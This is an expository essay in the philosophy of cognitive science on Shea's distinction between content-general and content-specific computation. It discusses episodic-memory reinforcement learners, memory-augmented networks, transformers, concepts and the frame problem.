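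Independence doesn't make a step content-general, however. To find someone's grandparent on the Romanov tree, we follow two lines upwards. This works no matter who is in the portraits, but only because the lines stand for descent. If the lines led from debtors to creditors, following two of them would lead to a creditor's creditor. The step to "grandparent" is therefore content-specific by the 2024 definition, even though any portrait can fill any role.

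### Modules, models and memory

A module, in Fodor's sense, is a mental system that processes one kind of input quickly and automatically, usually without access to what the rest of the mind knows. An image classifier resembles a module in these ways, but a module's computations need not be content-specific. Shea points out that Fodor pictured modules as having their own databases and applying classical operations to them. A vision module might store a hundred facts about light and shadow and reason from them with ordinary logic. Its steps would be content-general, even without access to the person's other beliefs. Conversely, many networks send activity from later layers back to earlier ones, which lets in information from elsewhere in the system, but they may still respond to it with steps learnt for one subject matter.

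Another contrast, between model-free and model-based learners, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A model-free learner records how good each action has turned out to be, while a model-based learner also represents how its surroundings work, such as which action leads to which outcome, and can use this to plan. An ordinary network trained on rewards is model-free, and its steps are largely content-specific.

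Yet the textbook model-free method is general. It keeps a table of values and, after each reward, moves the relevant value part of the way towards the reward. If an action has a value of 0.5, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. The same formula applies to every action in every situation. Since it works on quantities, it belongs near the general end of Shea's scale, along with arithmetic. The brain's map of places, by contrast, is a model of the animal's surroundings, but the brain uses it to find routes in a content-specific way.

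Lake and colleagues hold that the deepest divide is between systems that build models and systems that recognise patterns. Shea disagrees, and thinks their hybrid systems do better mainly because they can run general algorithms, rather than because they build models. The two cases above show that running general algorithms and building models are different properties, but they don't show which one explains the better performance. Testing that would require varying the two separately.

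The contrast between explicit and implicit information is closer to Shea's distinction, because everything a basic network has learnt is implicit in its weights. But its inputs, its outputs and the patterns in between are all explicit in his sense, since the network computes with them. A network can also have an explicit memory and use it in a content-specific way. Shea's example is the LSTM, a network that keeps a temporary record of earlier inputs and uses it as another input to the steps it has learnt. The rules of logic can also be implicit, as when a thinker follows them without representing them.

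### Rules, associations and bare inferential transitions

Psychologists have often contrasted following a rule with having an association. A rule treats its inputs the same way whatever their values, while an association leads from particular inputs to particular outputs. In 2021, Shea suggested that his distinction was a good way to make this contrast precise. By 2024 he had given up on the contrast, because a direct step from "x is a whale" to "x is a mammal" fits both descriptions. The step applies to complete thoughts, as a rule does (a thinker wouldn't make the same step from "x is not a whale"), but it probably comes from experience, as an association does.

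Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions* gives the closest rival to Shea's account. It defines a bare inferential transition as a step between language-like representations that happens because their structure fits a rule in the mind's architecture. If someone thinks "if p then q" and "p", the mind produces "q" unless a lower-level problem, such as a memory limit or a brain injury, prevents it. Merely wishing not to believe "q" can't block the step. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule or be conscious of the step.

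They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues as evidence. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then "p" for 50 milliseconds between masks, too briefly to be aware of it. This made "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" did not make "p" easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. So people seem to draw some logical inferences automatically, and content-general steps need not be slow or deliberate. This bears on Edouard Machery's review of Shea's book, which suspects that Shea's picture of the mind may turn into a generic dual-system theory, with explicit reasoning next to other processes. Even if Machery is right about the picture as a whole, the distinction between content-general and content-specific computation is not simply one between slow and fast.

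Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish inferences from associations by how they can change. Someone who infers that a fruit is yellow because it's a banana will stop doing so if they learn that bananas are really red and that pranksters had been painting them yellow. Reasons like this don't change an association. Breaking it requires repeatedly presenting each item without the other, a procedure related to what psychologists call extinction.

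They therefore disagree with Shea about steps such as the one from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured". On their view, either the thinker has the further thought that red things are coloured and applies a logical rule to it, or the step is an association that extinction would weaken. Shea allows a third possibility, a direct step that is a genuine inference but uses no further premise.

The table applies both accounts to the same steps.

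| Step | Content-specific or content-general? | Bare inferential transition? |
|---|---|---|
| From "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" to "Socrates is mortal" | Content-general | Yes |
| From "apples are red" to "apples are coloured", with no further premise | Content-specific | No; an association, if extinction weakens it |
| From "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", as a fixed routine | Content-specific | No; it follows a rule, but not a logical one |
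| From edges to a shape in an image classifier | Content-specific | No; the patterns are not language-like |
| From two stored patterns to the distance between them | Content-general | No; the step ignores any language-like structure |
| From "if p then q" and "q" to "p", as a built-in habit | Neither, because it isn't faithful | Yes; the rule doesn't have to be a good one |

The accounts differ because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask what triggers a step and what could change it, while Shea asks what makes it correct. A step could therefore be both an association and content-specific, and part of the dispute is about what "inference" means.

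But part of it is empirical. The routine in the third row shows that their definitions allow a step that is neither an association nor logical, so their claim that the step from "red" to "coloured" must be one or the other is a prediction about human minds. The prediction would be false if people made that step without a further premise and extinction didn't affect it. Shea's question is easier to ask about artificial networks because it doesn't require first establishing that a pattern has language-like parts.

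### Symbolic and subsymbolic systems

A sceptic might say that Shea has only renamed the distinction between symbolic and subsymbolic computation. On this view, classical programs are symbolic and compute in content-general ways, while trained networks are subsymbolic and compute in content-specific ways. Shea admits that in one sense he is describing a familiar distinction in a new way.

Shea answers that the term "symbolic" covers several properties: explicit memory, compositional structure, the use of models, processing by rules and, often, variables. A basic trained network lacks all of them, so when it fails at something, we can't tell from the label which missing property is responsible. At least the claim that these properties are separable is convincing, because in the cases above some occur without others.

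Shea's distinction is harder to separate from Fodor and Pylyshyn's idea of processes that respond to structure, but the two differ. The direct step from "whale" to "mammal" responds to structure but is content-specific, whereas measuring the distance between two patterns is content-general but needs no sentence-like structure.

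## The case for adding content-general computation to networks

Measuring the distance between two patterns may seem a minor ability, but Shea thinks that steps like it let networks get past a basic limit. His argument has four premises:

1. A basic trained network is a large collection of content-specific dispositions.
2. Such a network can take account of the past only by changing its own state, so it needs a disposition for every history it might meet.
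3. A system with an explicit memory (stored records that it reads and computes with) doesn't need all these dispositions.
4. Explicit memory helps most when the system applies the same procedure to whatever it retrieves.

Shea wants to keep content-specific steps because he concludes that a system does best with both trained dispositions and stored records. A trained disposition takes a lot of experience to acquire but then gives an answer quickly. A stored record can be useful after a single experience, but the system has to find it and work out what follows from it.

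### One disposition for every history

Shea calls the difficulty in the second premise the if-then problem. Suppose an animal notices one evening that a tree has come into fruit. The next morning it has to turn left or right, and the best choice depends on what it saw. If it keeps no record of the tree, it can choose well only if seeing the fruit changed its state and that change lasts through everything it sees in between. In effect, the animal responds to the whole chain of observations at once.

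With k possible observations at each of n steps, there are kⁿ possible histories. If k is 10, there are a million histories after six steps and 10²⁰ after twenty. A record of twenty observations has only twenty entries, but a table with a row for every possible twenty-step history would take about 3,000 years to fill at a billion rows a second.

This is a count of histories, though, and a system may need far fewer parts than that. For example, a network might read a string of twenty zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones is odd. There are about a million such strings, but the network needs only two internal states, "odd so far" and "even so far", and a rule for switching between them.

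Shea acknowledges that a deep network is not a look-up table, because later layers can reuse what an earlier layer has computed. A fur detector, for example, can help to recognise both dogs and cats. A network also needs few units to tell histories apart. Sixty-seven binary units can form more than 10²⁰ patterns, enough to give every history in the example its own state.

The harder part is learning what to do in each state. If one rule covers all the histories, as in the odd-or-even task, a network might learn it from a small sample. If knowing the right response to one history barely helps predict the right response to another, training has to cover them all, region by region. The second premise therefore depends on the first, since it holds only if the network's steps are content-specific and not if the network has learnt a general rule.

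Shea treats the first premise as an empirical claim. His main evidence is Güçlü and van Gerven's analysis of an image-classifying network, whose successive layers seem to go from contrasts and edges to textures and parts of objects. This suggests that the network maps different arrangements of edges to different shapes without a common principle. The analysis is reasonable evidence about image classifiers but weaker evidence about networks in general, and Shea accepts that the right task and architecture could lead a network to learn content-general steps.

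### Gallistel and King on read/write memory

The if-then problem comes from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, who has long argued that brains must contain a memory they can write to and read from. In Gallistel and King's *Memory and the computational brain* (2010), the chapter on architectures begins with look-up tables, under the label "If-Then Implementation", then adds internal states, and finally adds a memory made of registers, where a machine can store a value and fetch it later.

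One of their arguments, as Shea reports it, concerns functions with many inputs. Suppose a machine has to add ten two-digit numbers. A table of all the possible lists would need 100¹⁰ rows, or 10²⁰ again. A machine that can add two numbers only has to do so nine times, feeding each result into the next addition. But the adder needs both inputs at once, so a series of steps that each take a single number can't replace it. If one of the numbers arrived yesterday, the machine must have stored it in a form the adder can use.

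Proponents also make the practical argument that, in some eighty years of experiments with computing machines, every design that had proved useful by 2010 kept its memory separate from its processor.

In *The physical basis of memory*, Gallistel (2020) describes desert ants, some of which foraged across a Tunisian salt pan for over an hour and covered more than 1,200 metres. An ant tracks its position by adding the direction and length of each step to a running total. If it has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north, the total is (30, 40). Reversing this gives (−30, −40), so its nest is 50 metres to the south-west. When the ant finds food, it copies the total into another part of its memory so that it can return to the food later.

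The ant also shows how to avoid the if-then problem without keeping a full record. Countless routes lead to the same total, and the ant can forget which one it took because it needs only the total to get home. This works when the system can predict what will matter. Gallistel would presumably reply that it often can't. A parent asked whether they can stop at the cleaners before collecting the children draws on remembered distances, driving times and parking delays, which they didn't store for that purpose. Keeping the facts themselves is safer when nobody can foresee which computation will need them.

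Critics mostly object to what Gallistel concludes about networks. *Against neuroclassicism* (Morgan, 2020) argues that Gallistel's critique misunderstands how computability theory constrains theories of natural computing mechanisms. Computability theory shows that a machine with a finite number of states can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long texts, because it may have to count any number of open brackets. But every physical machine, including a laptop, has a finite number of states, so this result alone can't show that laptops have something that brains or networks lack.

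A review of Gallistel and King's book, *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), accepts that many cognitive functions need a read/write memory but argues that networks have room for one. Gallistel and King themselves mention two candidates, activity that keeps circulating and the strengths of connections. The review also calls digital computers a very specialised kind of neural network. *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* agrees, because digital computers are very large networks of logic gates. If so, some neural networks do have a readable memory, but Shea's argument requires only that basic trained networks lack one.

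### Interference between tasks

A network that stores what it has learnt in its weights also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys what it learnt before. Suppose an output unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 0.5. Its first task is to give 1 when both inputs are 1, and it already does this because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Its second task is to give 0 when only the first input is 1. Training on the second task alone brings the first weight down to 0 and leaves the second weight unchanged, because the second input is 0. The unit now does the second task correctly but gives 0.5 instead of 1 on the first.

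Weights of 0 and 1 would do both tasks, and training that alternated between the tasks would approach those weights. The problem therefore comes from learning the tasks one after another, and mixing old examples with new ones helps.

The usual precaution is to change the weights only slightly each time, which makes learning slow. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria et al., 2017) gives this as one reason the game-playing networks of the time needed so much practice. A deep Q-network, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, took over 200 hours of play to reach scores that a person reaches in about two hours.

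An explicit memory avoids this kind of interference because adding a record leaves the other records as they were.

### Neural episodic control, step by step

Shea's examples of networks with an explicit memory include a system that Pritzel and colleagues built to speed up learning. It plays video games and keeps a separate memory for each action, such as "left" or "right". Each record has a key, which is a vector representing a past screen, and a value, which estimates the total reward that followed from taking that action there. Later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones.

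When a new screen appears, a convolutional network turns its pixels into a key, h. For each action, the system then compares h with the stored keys and takes a weighted average of their values:

estimate = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = k(h, hᵢ) / Σⱼ k(h, hⱼ)

Here hᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of record i, and k measures how close two keys are:

k(h, hᵢ) = 1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + δ)

The term ‖h − hᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the keys, and δ, set to 0.001, prevents division by zero when the keys are identical. To save time, the system uses only the 50 nearest records, which it finds with an approximate search.

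Suppose the memory for "left" has two records, at distances of 1 and 2 from the current key, with values of 10 and 2. Ignoring δ, their closeness scores are 1 and 1/4, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The estimate for "left" is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. If the memory for "right" gives an estimate of 5, the system goes left. (In training it occasionally picks an action at random, so that it keeps exploring.)

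The system then adds up the discounted rewards over the next 100 steps, plus an estimate from memory of what will come after them, and stores the total as a new record. Suppose going left turned out badly and the total is only 3. If the same key comes up again, the new record is at a distance of 0 and has a closeness score of 1,000, which far outweighs the others. The estimate for "left" falls to about 3.01, so after one bad experience the system now goes right.

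Meanwhile, the system slowly trains the convolutional network on a sample of recent experience, so that its keys lead to better estimates. This brings back some risk of interference, because changing the network changes the key that a familiar screen produces. Pritzel and colleagues rely on the network changing slowly enough for the old keys to remain useful. The memory holds at most 500,000 records per action. Once it is full, new records replace those that have gone longest without being among the nearest matches.

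### Results on Atari games

Pritzel and colleagues tested the system on 57 Atari games and compared it with deep Q-networks and with the simpler system from *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016). The simpler system takes a plain average of the nearest records, and the version in this comparison made its keys with a fixed random formula instead of a trained network. The table gives the median score across games, where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is human performance. A million frames is about five hours of play.

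| Frames of play | Neural episodic control | Model-free episodic control | Deep Q-network | Deep Q-network with prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.7% | 12.8% | −0.7% | −2.4% |
| 10 million | 54.6% | 45.4% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| 20 million | 72.0% | 55.9% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| 40 million | 83.3% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 89.0% |

The systems with episodic memory learnt much faster at first, but the better of the two deep Q-networks had overtaken them by 40 million frames. By then, neural episodic control had fallen behind both deep Q-networks on mean score, with 145 per cent against 151 and 332 per cent, though a few very high results can dominate a mean.

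A deep Q-network also has an explicit memory. It stores its last million or so experiences in a "replay buffer" and trains on random samples from it, but it doesn't use the buffer when it chooses an action. So stored records alone can't explain the early lead. The episodic systems add a procedure that applies the records directly to the current choice, which supports Shea's fourth premise.

The support is limited because the systems also differed in other ways. Deep Q-networks shrink all rewards to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, which hides the difference between small and large rewards, while the episodic systems use the true scores. Using true scores helped neural episodic control on games such as Ms. Pac-Man, but it also learnt faster than deep Q-networks on Pong and Boxing, where the shrinking makes no difference. Neural episodic control also carries information about a reward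 back over many steps at once. This alone doesn't explain its lead, because Retrace(λ) and Q\*(λ), two other methods designed to spread that information faster, were still at about zero after a million frames. Pritzel and colleagues only speculate that the memory, the many-step estimates and the trained keys work in combination.

Blundell and colleagues suggest that the lead disappeared because ordinary networks can generalise beyond nearby cases, which helps in the later stages of a game. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) also criticised how both episodic methods generalise, and argued that these methods and deep Q-networks complement each other. That fits Shea's view that each style of computation makes up for the other's weaknesses.

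### Does closeness track value?

Shea classes the look-up in these systems as content-general because it treats every state in the same way. But convolution also treats every input in the same way, and it is content-specific. Content-generality depends on whether the step would remain faithful if the subject matter changed.

Estimating a state's value by averaging the values of similar states is riskier than computing the distance between two patterns, because the estimate is faithful only if states that are close together in the space have similar values. Blundell and colleagues warn that this condition can fail. In a three-dimensional maze, a change in lighting can make two views of the same spot look very different, although the best action is the same. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player can pick up an item that makes dangerous enemies vulnerable. Screens from before and after may differ by only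 a few pixels, but going towards an enemy is a mistake in the first and earns a large reward in the second.

Neural episodic control deals with this by training the network that makes the keys. Training on rewards tends to move apart the keys of screens that look alike but differ in value. The average is then a good estimate, but only because the network has learnt what matters in that game.

On a strict reading of the 2024 definition, the averaging step is content-specific, like induction, which works for "green" but not for "grue". If the distinction is a matter of degree, the step is near the general end, because it would work for any subject for which a network can learn a suitable space. Shea's example is therefore less purely content-general than he suggests, but it illustrates the combination he recommends well: content-specific learning provides the space, and a general rule operates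 in it.

Some of the early success came from exact repetition rather than similarity. Blundell and colleagues found that their system often met exactly the same state again, from about 10 per cent of the time in Frostbite to 60 per cent in Q\*bert. It could then predict that what followed last time would follow again. This rule works for any subject in which chance plays little part. Chance could mislead their system because it kept only the highest reward that had ever followed an action, so after one lottery win it would keep predicting the jackpot. In their maze tasks, exact repeats made up less than 0.1 per cent of cases, and the system still learnt quickly to collect apples, so there it must have relied on similarity.

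### The differentiable neural computer

In these episodic systems, the designers decided what to store and how to look it up. The differentiable neural computer, which Graves and colleagues described in 2016, learns much of this. A network called the controller is connected to a table of memory slots. At each step, the controller can write to the table and can read from it by producing a key, which retrieves a blend of the slots whose contents best match. Every operation is differentiable, so backpropagation can train the controller to choose what to write and what to look up.

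Shea reports that Graves and colleagues saw two advantages in this design. The memory can be extended without retraining the rest of the system, and the system can learn a procedure that doesn't depend on the particular values it is working with. Such systems have learnt to draw inferences from short texts and to find routes through a transport network. Shea also cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which such a system learnt to tell who played which role in a story, even when the answer went against the patterns in its training stories. This is better evidence of a content-general step than good performance on familiar material, because a system that had only learnt who usually plays which role would have got the answer wrong.

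Shea presents the differentiable neural computer as an early version of the design behind episodic control, but the two use memory differently. Pritzel and colleagues note that systems like the differentiable neural computer usually erase their memory at the end of each episode, using it as a temporary workspace, whereas neural episodic control keeps its records from one game to the next. They also chose to store every experience because learning when to write can take a long time. A learnt memory therefore doesn't automatically bring the fast learning that makes episodic control attractive. The differentiable neural computer was also hard to scale to large problems.

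### Networks that learn to learn

Meta-reinforcement learning makes fast learning possible without a separate store. Researchers train a network on many related problems, such as working out which of several pictures is most likely to bring a reward, with different pictures and different odds each time. The trained network can handle a new problem of this kind without changing its weights, because the outcome of each choice alters its activity, which affects its next choice. If a picture stops bringing rewards, the network soon switches to another.

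Shea admits this success shows that dispositions can do more than Gallistel and King suppose. He still thinks it relies on an elaborate set of if-then dispositions, which suits fairly short chains of input but will require too many resources as the chains get longer.

That classification is open to question. If the network's activity carries out a learning rule that works for any pictures and any odds, then the rule is fairly content-general, even though the network learnt it and stores it in its weights. If the rule works only for pictures like those in training, Shea's description is right. Testing the network on unfamiliar kinds of stimuli would help to settle this. The absence of a separate memory doesn't, since Shea himself says that networks can learn content-general steps and that such steps don't require explicit memory. Pritzel and colleagues mention a separate, practical drawback,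 which is that a network may take arbitrarily long to learn such a rule.

### Long contexts and external memory

Shea also puts large language models on the if-then side. On his account, a transformer treats a long prompt as one long input and relies on an enormous number of weights to respond correctly. He notes that longer prompts require much more computing power and more weights, and takes this as a symptom of the weakness Gallistel identified.

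But attention has the same form as the look-up in neural episodic control. Both return a sum of stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. A transformer stores a key and a value for each token in a text and can use them when processing later tokens. By the standard Shea applies to episodic control, these stored keys and values are an explicit memory, though one that lasts only as long as the text.

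The amount of computation in attention also doesn't grow in the way the if-then problem implies. In a text of 1,000 tokens, where each token is compared with itself and all earlier ones, an attention head makes 500,500 comparisons. Doubling the length roughly quadruples this to about two million, while the number of possible texts, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, rises from about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ to about 10⁹³⁹⁸. The same learnt weights produce the keys and queries at every position, so a longer text doesn't in itself require more weights, although a model may need training on long texts to handle them well. The extra computation comes from searching a memory, and neural episodic control needs a similar kind of computation.

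Shea's evidence about length is also old. He cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4, which could take in thousands of words, was poor at tasks that need a longer memory, such as writing a novel with a coherent plot. By 2025, several commercial models accepted a million tokens. Gallistel's form of the if-then problem, in which a network needs separate machinery for every possible history, does not limit these models.

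A narrower version of the problem remains, because a model that retrieves a fact must then use it sensibly. Shea argues that when a trained network receives its memories as extra input, they act as further cues for dispositions it already has. His example is a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, in which a language model controls each character. The program records everything that happens to a character and adds a few relevant events to the model's prompt, so that the character acts consistently with its past. If the model has only content-specific dispositions, this will work in situations that resemble its training but may fail elsewhere. If it has also learnt general ways of combining facts, it can use a memory of something new. The case for content-general computation therefore now rests mainly on the fourth premise, and whether a transformer needs any addition depends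 on what it has already learnt.

External memory also has the drawback that it must be searched. Park and colleagues' program chooses which events to retrieve by scoring how recent, important and relevant they are. It judges relevance by comparing the current situation with every event in the character's record, so the longer the character lives, the more there is to search. This is a small instance of what philosophers call the frame problem.

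## Concepts as a link between the two kinds of computation in human thought

People remember far more than Park and colleagues' characters do, yet they don't seem to search their memories event by event. Shea thinks concepts help to explain this. He uses "concepts" to mean the parts that make up people's thoughts when they deliberate. He claims that the same concept can enter both content-general and content-specific transitions, which lets people use the two kinds of computation together.

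On this account, a concept is a label in working memory, the small store in which people hold and rearrange what they are currently thinking about. The label for Paris can combine with any other label to form a thought, such as "Paris is a capital" or even "Paris is asleep", and people can reason logically with that thought. The label also gives access to stored information about Paris. Some of this information is in beliefs, which have the same sentence-like form as thoughts. The rest is in special-purpose systems for perception, movement, places and feelings, which compute mostly in content-specific ways. Shea therefore compares a concept to a plug-and-play device with a plug at each end.

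### Deciding to visit Paris

Shea imagines someone who thinks of Paris and then decides to go there. The person might reach this decision by reasoning. She recalls that Paris is the capital of France, that France is in Europe, and that she wants to visit every European capital. It follows that she wants to visit Paris. This inference is content-general, because the same pattern would work for someone who wants to read every novel by Tolstoy and remembers that *Resurrection* is one of them.

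She might also form the same intention by imagining the city. The same label calls up elegant streets, lively cafés and a shady spot in a garden, drawn from her memories and from stereotypes. These scenes give her a pleasant feeling, which leads her to form the intention. These steps are content-specific. Her feeling is reliable only because the scenes resemble Paris and her feelings reflect what she enjoys. If the remembered streets were in Lisbon, the feeling might be just as strong, but she would learn little about Paris from it.

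Imagining a situation can also give people answers they can't reach by reasoning. Shea cites an experiment by Schwartz and Black, who asked people how far they could tip various glasses of water before the water spilled. People who reasoned usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass got it right. Presumably, their motor systems had learnt something from experience that the people themselves had never put into words.

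Once people have such an answer, they can reason with it. Someone who imagines loading a chair into a car can store the conclusion "If I turn the chair on its side, it will fit", and doesn't have to imagine the scene again. Learning can also go the other way. Barron and colleagues asked participants to imagine unfamiliar foods, such as tea jelly. At first the participants had to imagine tea and jelly separately, but with repetition they could imagine the combination directly.

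### Labels and stored information

A label in working memory is temporary. The pattern of brain activity that labels Paris today may differ from yesterday's, and yesterday's pattern may now label something else. According to Shea, both are labels for the same concept if they connect to the same body of stored information, which persists even as its details change.

Studies of brain damage support the separation of stored information from the means of using it. People with semantic dementia lose the information, so they can't name a cup they are shown or say what it is for. People with semantic aphasia fail many of the same tests but do much better when the task is simple or they get a cue, so they still seem to have the information. This is only indirect evidence for labels, because semantic aphasia is part of a wider problem with controlling thought, which might have other explanations.

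The account also leaves open what the labels are. In *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, Margolis considers whether they might be words of a natural language, since people often talk a problem through in their heads. But he notes that some people with severe language impairments can still solve problems in arithmetic and logic. He also suggests a weaker role for language, which is to make unusual combinations, such as "colourless green ideas", easier to form. Shea finds this plausible and regards the question as empirical.

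### Two ways to learn a category

Psychologists have found that people can learn to categorise things in two ways, and Shea assigns one to each end of the plug-and-play device. He relies mainly on work by Ashby and colleagues. In a typical experiment, participants sort discs with stripes of varying width and angle into categories A and B, and find out after each disc whether they were right. In one version, a simple rule works, such as "wide stripes are A". In the other, the answer depends on both properties at once, so a disc might be an A if its score for width is higher than its score for angle. This rule is hard to put into words, but people can learn it with practice.

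The two kinds of learning respond differently to the same changes:

| Change or condition | Simple rule | Combination of properties |
|---|---|---|
| A second task that occupies working memory | Impairs learning | Has little effect |
| Feedback | Helpful but not essential | Essential, and must come soon after the response |
| Swapping the response buttons | Not a particular difficulty | Impairs learning |
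| Reporting the basis for the answer | People can state the rule | People's reports may be inaccurate |

Applying an explicit rule is content-general. Someone who knows that anything with long legs and no spots is a "flug" can apply that rule the same way as any other rule. Assigning something to a category by weighing its visible properties is content-specific, because the weights are right only for that category.

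The experiments are good evidence that people have both routes. But participants learn different categories in the two versions, so the results don't show that people can reach the same label by either route. Everyday cases suggest that they can. A birdwatcher may recognise one heron at a glance and work out from a field guide that another, distant bird must be a heron, and will treat both as sightings of the same kind of bird.

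### Rebuilding dual-process theory

Dual-process theories divide thinking into type 1 processes, which are fast and automatic, and type 2 processes, which are slow and take effort. Some logical inference seems to be type 1. Reverberi and colleagues' experiment with briefly flashed premises suggests that people automatically infer "q" from "if p then q" and "p", a step called modus ponens. Shea reports that the researchers didn't find the same for modus tollens, the step from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", although both steps are content-general.

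Shea therefore proposes to treat the two types as ways in which a process can run, instead of as two separate systems. What matters is how much the process depends on working memory, which is a matter of degree. Type 2 processes interfere with each other because they compete for this limited store. Whether a step is content-general is a separate question, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Depends little on working memory | Depends heavily on working memory |
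|---|---|---|
| Content-general | Modus ponens with a briefly flashed premise | Identifying a bird from a rule in a field guide |
| Content-specific | Recognising a bird at a glance | Imagining whether a chair will fit in a car |

Deliberation usually mixes the two kinds of computation. A person holds a few labels in working memory, which takes effort, and the labels set off automatic processes whose results the person can then think about. This version of the theory is compatible with people doing logic quickly, but it predicts less than the simple version, because we can no longer tell what kind of computation a step is from its speed.

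### How the link could be built

Shea doesn't commit to one mechanism, but existing models show how such a link might work. LISA, a model by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, uses timing to represent who has which role. When it represents that John loves the girl, the units for John fire together with the units for the lover's role, and the units for the girl fire at a different moment, together with those for the loved one's role. If John becomes the loved one, only the timing changes, so the same units represent him in both roles. These units also connect to a shared pool of units for properties, such as being human, which lets the model use one situation to retrieve a similar one from memory.

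Chris Eliasmith's semantic pointers are compact patterns that a network makes by compressing more detailed ones, such as the sight of a dog. The network can combine these pointers and later expand them into approximations of the originals. It can combine them by circular convolution, which shortens the kind of pattern Smolensky used. Smolensky's method represented "John loves the girl" as (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, 1.4). In this example, circular convolution amounts to adding the first number to the fourth and the second to the third, which gives (2.8, 0). For "the girl loves John", the result is (0, 0.4). The combined pattern has only as many numbers as the vector for John alone, but the network can only recover the parts approximately.

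A semantic pointer keeps some of the structure of what it compresses, whereas Shea's labels can be arbitrary. Heemskerk and Piccinini prefer compression. On their view, a concept discards detail when someone puts an imagined scene into words and helps to generate new detail when someone imagines what a sentence describes. Shea agrees that compression is important but points out a limit. If joint activity in the brain's map represents closeness in space, compressing the representations of places won't enable the map to represent who loves whom.

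People imagine the dog differently when they think "dog bites man" than when they think "man bites dog". According to Shea, models that keep labels independent of their contents also don't explain how a label's role affects what it calls up. He tentatively suggests that the label "dog" covers a region in a space of possible appearances, and that only part of this region contains appearances of dogs doing something. People use such differences in appearance to see who is biting whom. If the connections that let them do this also work in reverse, "dog" in the role of biter would call up only that part of the region.

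### The frame problem

The more information a label gives access to, the harder it is to select what matters. The term "frame problem" originally referred to a difficulty with updating beliefs. Someone who learns that a ball has moved to another room shouldn't have to check whether it has also changed colour. Shea addresses the broader problem of finding relevant information without checking everything. Almost any fact could turn out to be relevant. Deforestation in Borneo, for example, matters to someone choosing breakfast if the margarine contains palm oil. Jerry Fodor thought the workings of central cognition were the great mystery of cognitive science because no one had explained how people find what is relevant.

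Trained networks largely avoid the problem of searching for relevant information, because training builds assumptions about relevance into their weights. But the if-then problem limits what they can do with these assumptions, and adding explicit memories brings back the need to search. Shea suggests that people handle this by using their trained systems to search.

His main example is a similarity space, in which things with similar properties are close together. Suppose training has placed tigers at (10, 0) and dolphins at (4.4, 4.2), and the direction (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to size and (0.8, −0.6) to danger. An animal's score for each property is the dot product of its position with that property's direction. Tigers and dolphins both score 6 for size, but tigers score 8 for danger and dolphins only 1. So thinking of a tiger could bring a dolphin to mind when size matters but not when danger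 does. Grand and colleagues found that a trained model and human participants arranged these animals similarly, close together on size and far apart on danger.

Brain recordings also provide evidence of such spaces. Huth and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people listening to hours of radio stories, and could predict activity in many areas of the cortex from the words they heard. One dimension of this activity ran from perceptual and physical categories to social and emotional ones. This shows that the brain organises meanings along such dimensions, but not that people find relevant memories by moving along them.

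In the breakfast example, a person who has learnt to compare foods by their environmental impact will place margarine far from sliced apple in her similarity space, and this difference may bring palm oil to mind. She can then use general reasoning to conclude that if buying the margarine supports deforestation, and she doesn't want to support deforestation, she shouldn't buy it. The similarity space doesn't have to contain this conclusion, and she doesn't have to search everything she knows about breakfast to reach it.

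Concepts also let people draw on several systems to think about one situation. Shea imagines a great aunt arriving at a family gathering. His sense of physical space suggests that she will take the gap on the sofa, and his sense of the family's relationships suggests that she will then be rude to the relative next to her. Each system contributes only a point or two, so he has few points to consider.

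Shea calls this a partial solution because people still overlook things. They also rely on deliberate aids, which they would hardly need if they always remembered what was relevant. For example, they ask "who, what, where, when, why?" or remind each other to find out what cooking fuel is available before a mountaineering trip.

### Machery's objections

In a 2026 review of the book, Machery asks what ties a label to its body of information. Thinking about cats can call up an image of a cat, but it can also make someone think of poetry. If both count as connected to the concept, its body of information could include everything the person knows. Restricting it to information about cats doesn't obviously help, because it is unclear what would make a motor programme count as being about cats.

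A reply could draw on the book's distinction between information that characterises a thing and a bare association, such as the one between salt and pepper. Going from "cat" to an expectation of soft fur can be right or wrong about cats, whereas drifting from cats to poetry isn't right or wrong about anything. The same test could apply to a stroking movement, which may or may not suit a cat's size and shape. It works less well for feelings. If someone feels happy at the thought of cats because of a childhood pet, it is hard to say whether that feeling characterises cats or is merely associated with them.

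Machery also sees a conflict with formal reasoning. If reasoning depends only on the form of thoughts, a reasoner must recognise a concept by its label's own properties, not by the label's connection to stored information. Shea suggested to him that a label keeps the same form within an episode of reasoning but not from one episode to the next. Machery asks why a label that can keep its form within an episode can't also keep it across episodes.

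Perhaps it can, but logic only requires a label to keep the same meaning within an argument. A mathematician can use x for a length in one proof and for a price in the next. Temporary labels do require an extra matching step, though. When someone recalls "All humans are mortal" in the middle of an argument, "human" has to receive the label the argument already uses for it before formal reasoning can proceed, and this matching depends on the stored information.

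Machery's objection to the solution of the frame problem, that similarity is not relevance, is harder to answer. A similarity space helps only if the person compares things along the right dimension, and choosing that dimension seems to be the frame problem again. Shea holds that the other concepts in a thought can determine the dimension, just as "green" means a different shade when combined with "leaf" than with "sea". That seems plausible for familiar combinations, where the person has learned from experience which dimensions matter. In a new situation, people may lack that experience, so they may have to rely on deliberate strategies or may miss what matters.

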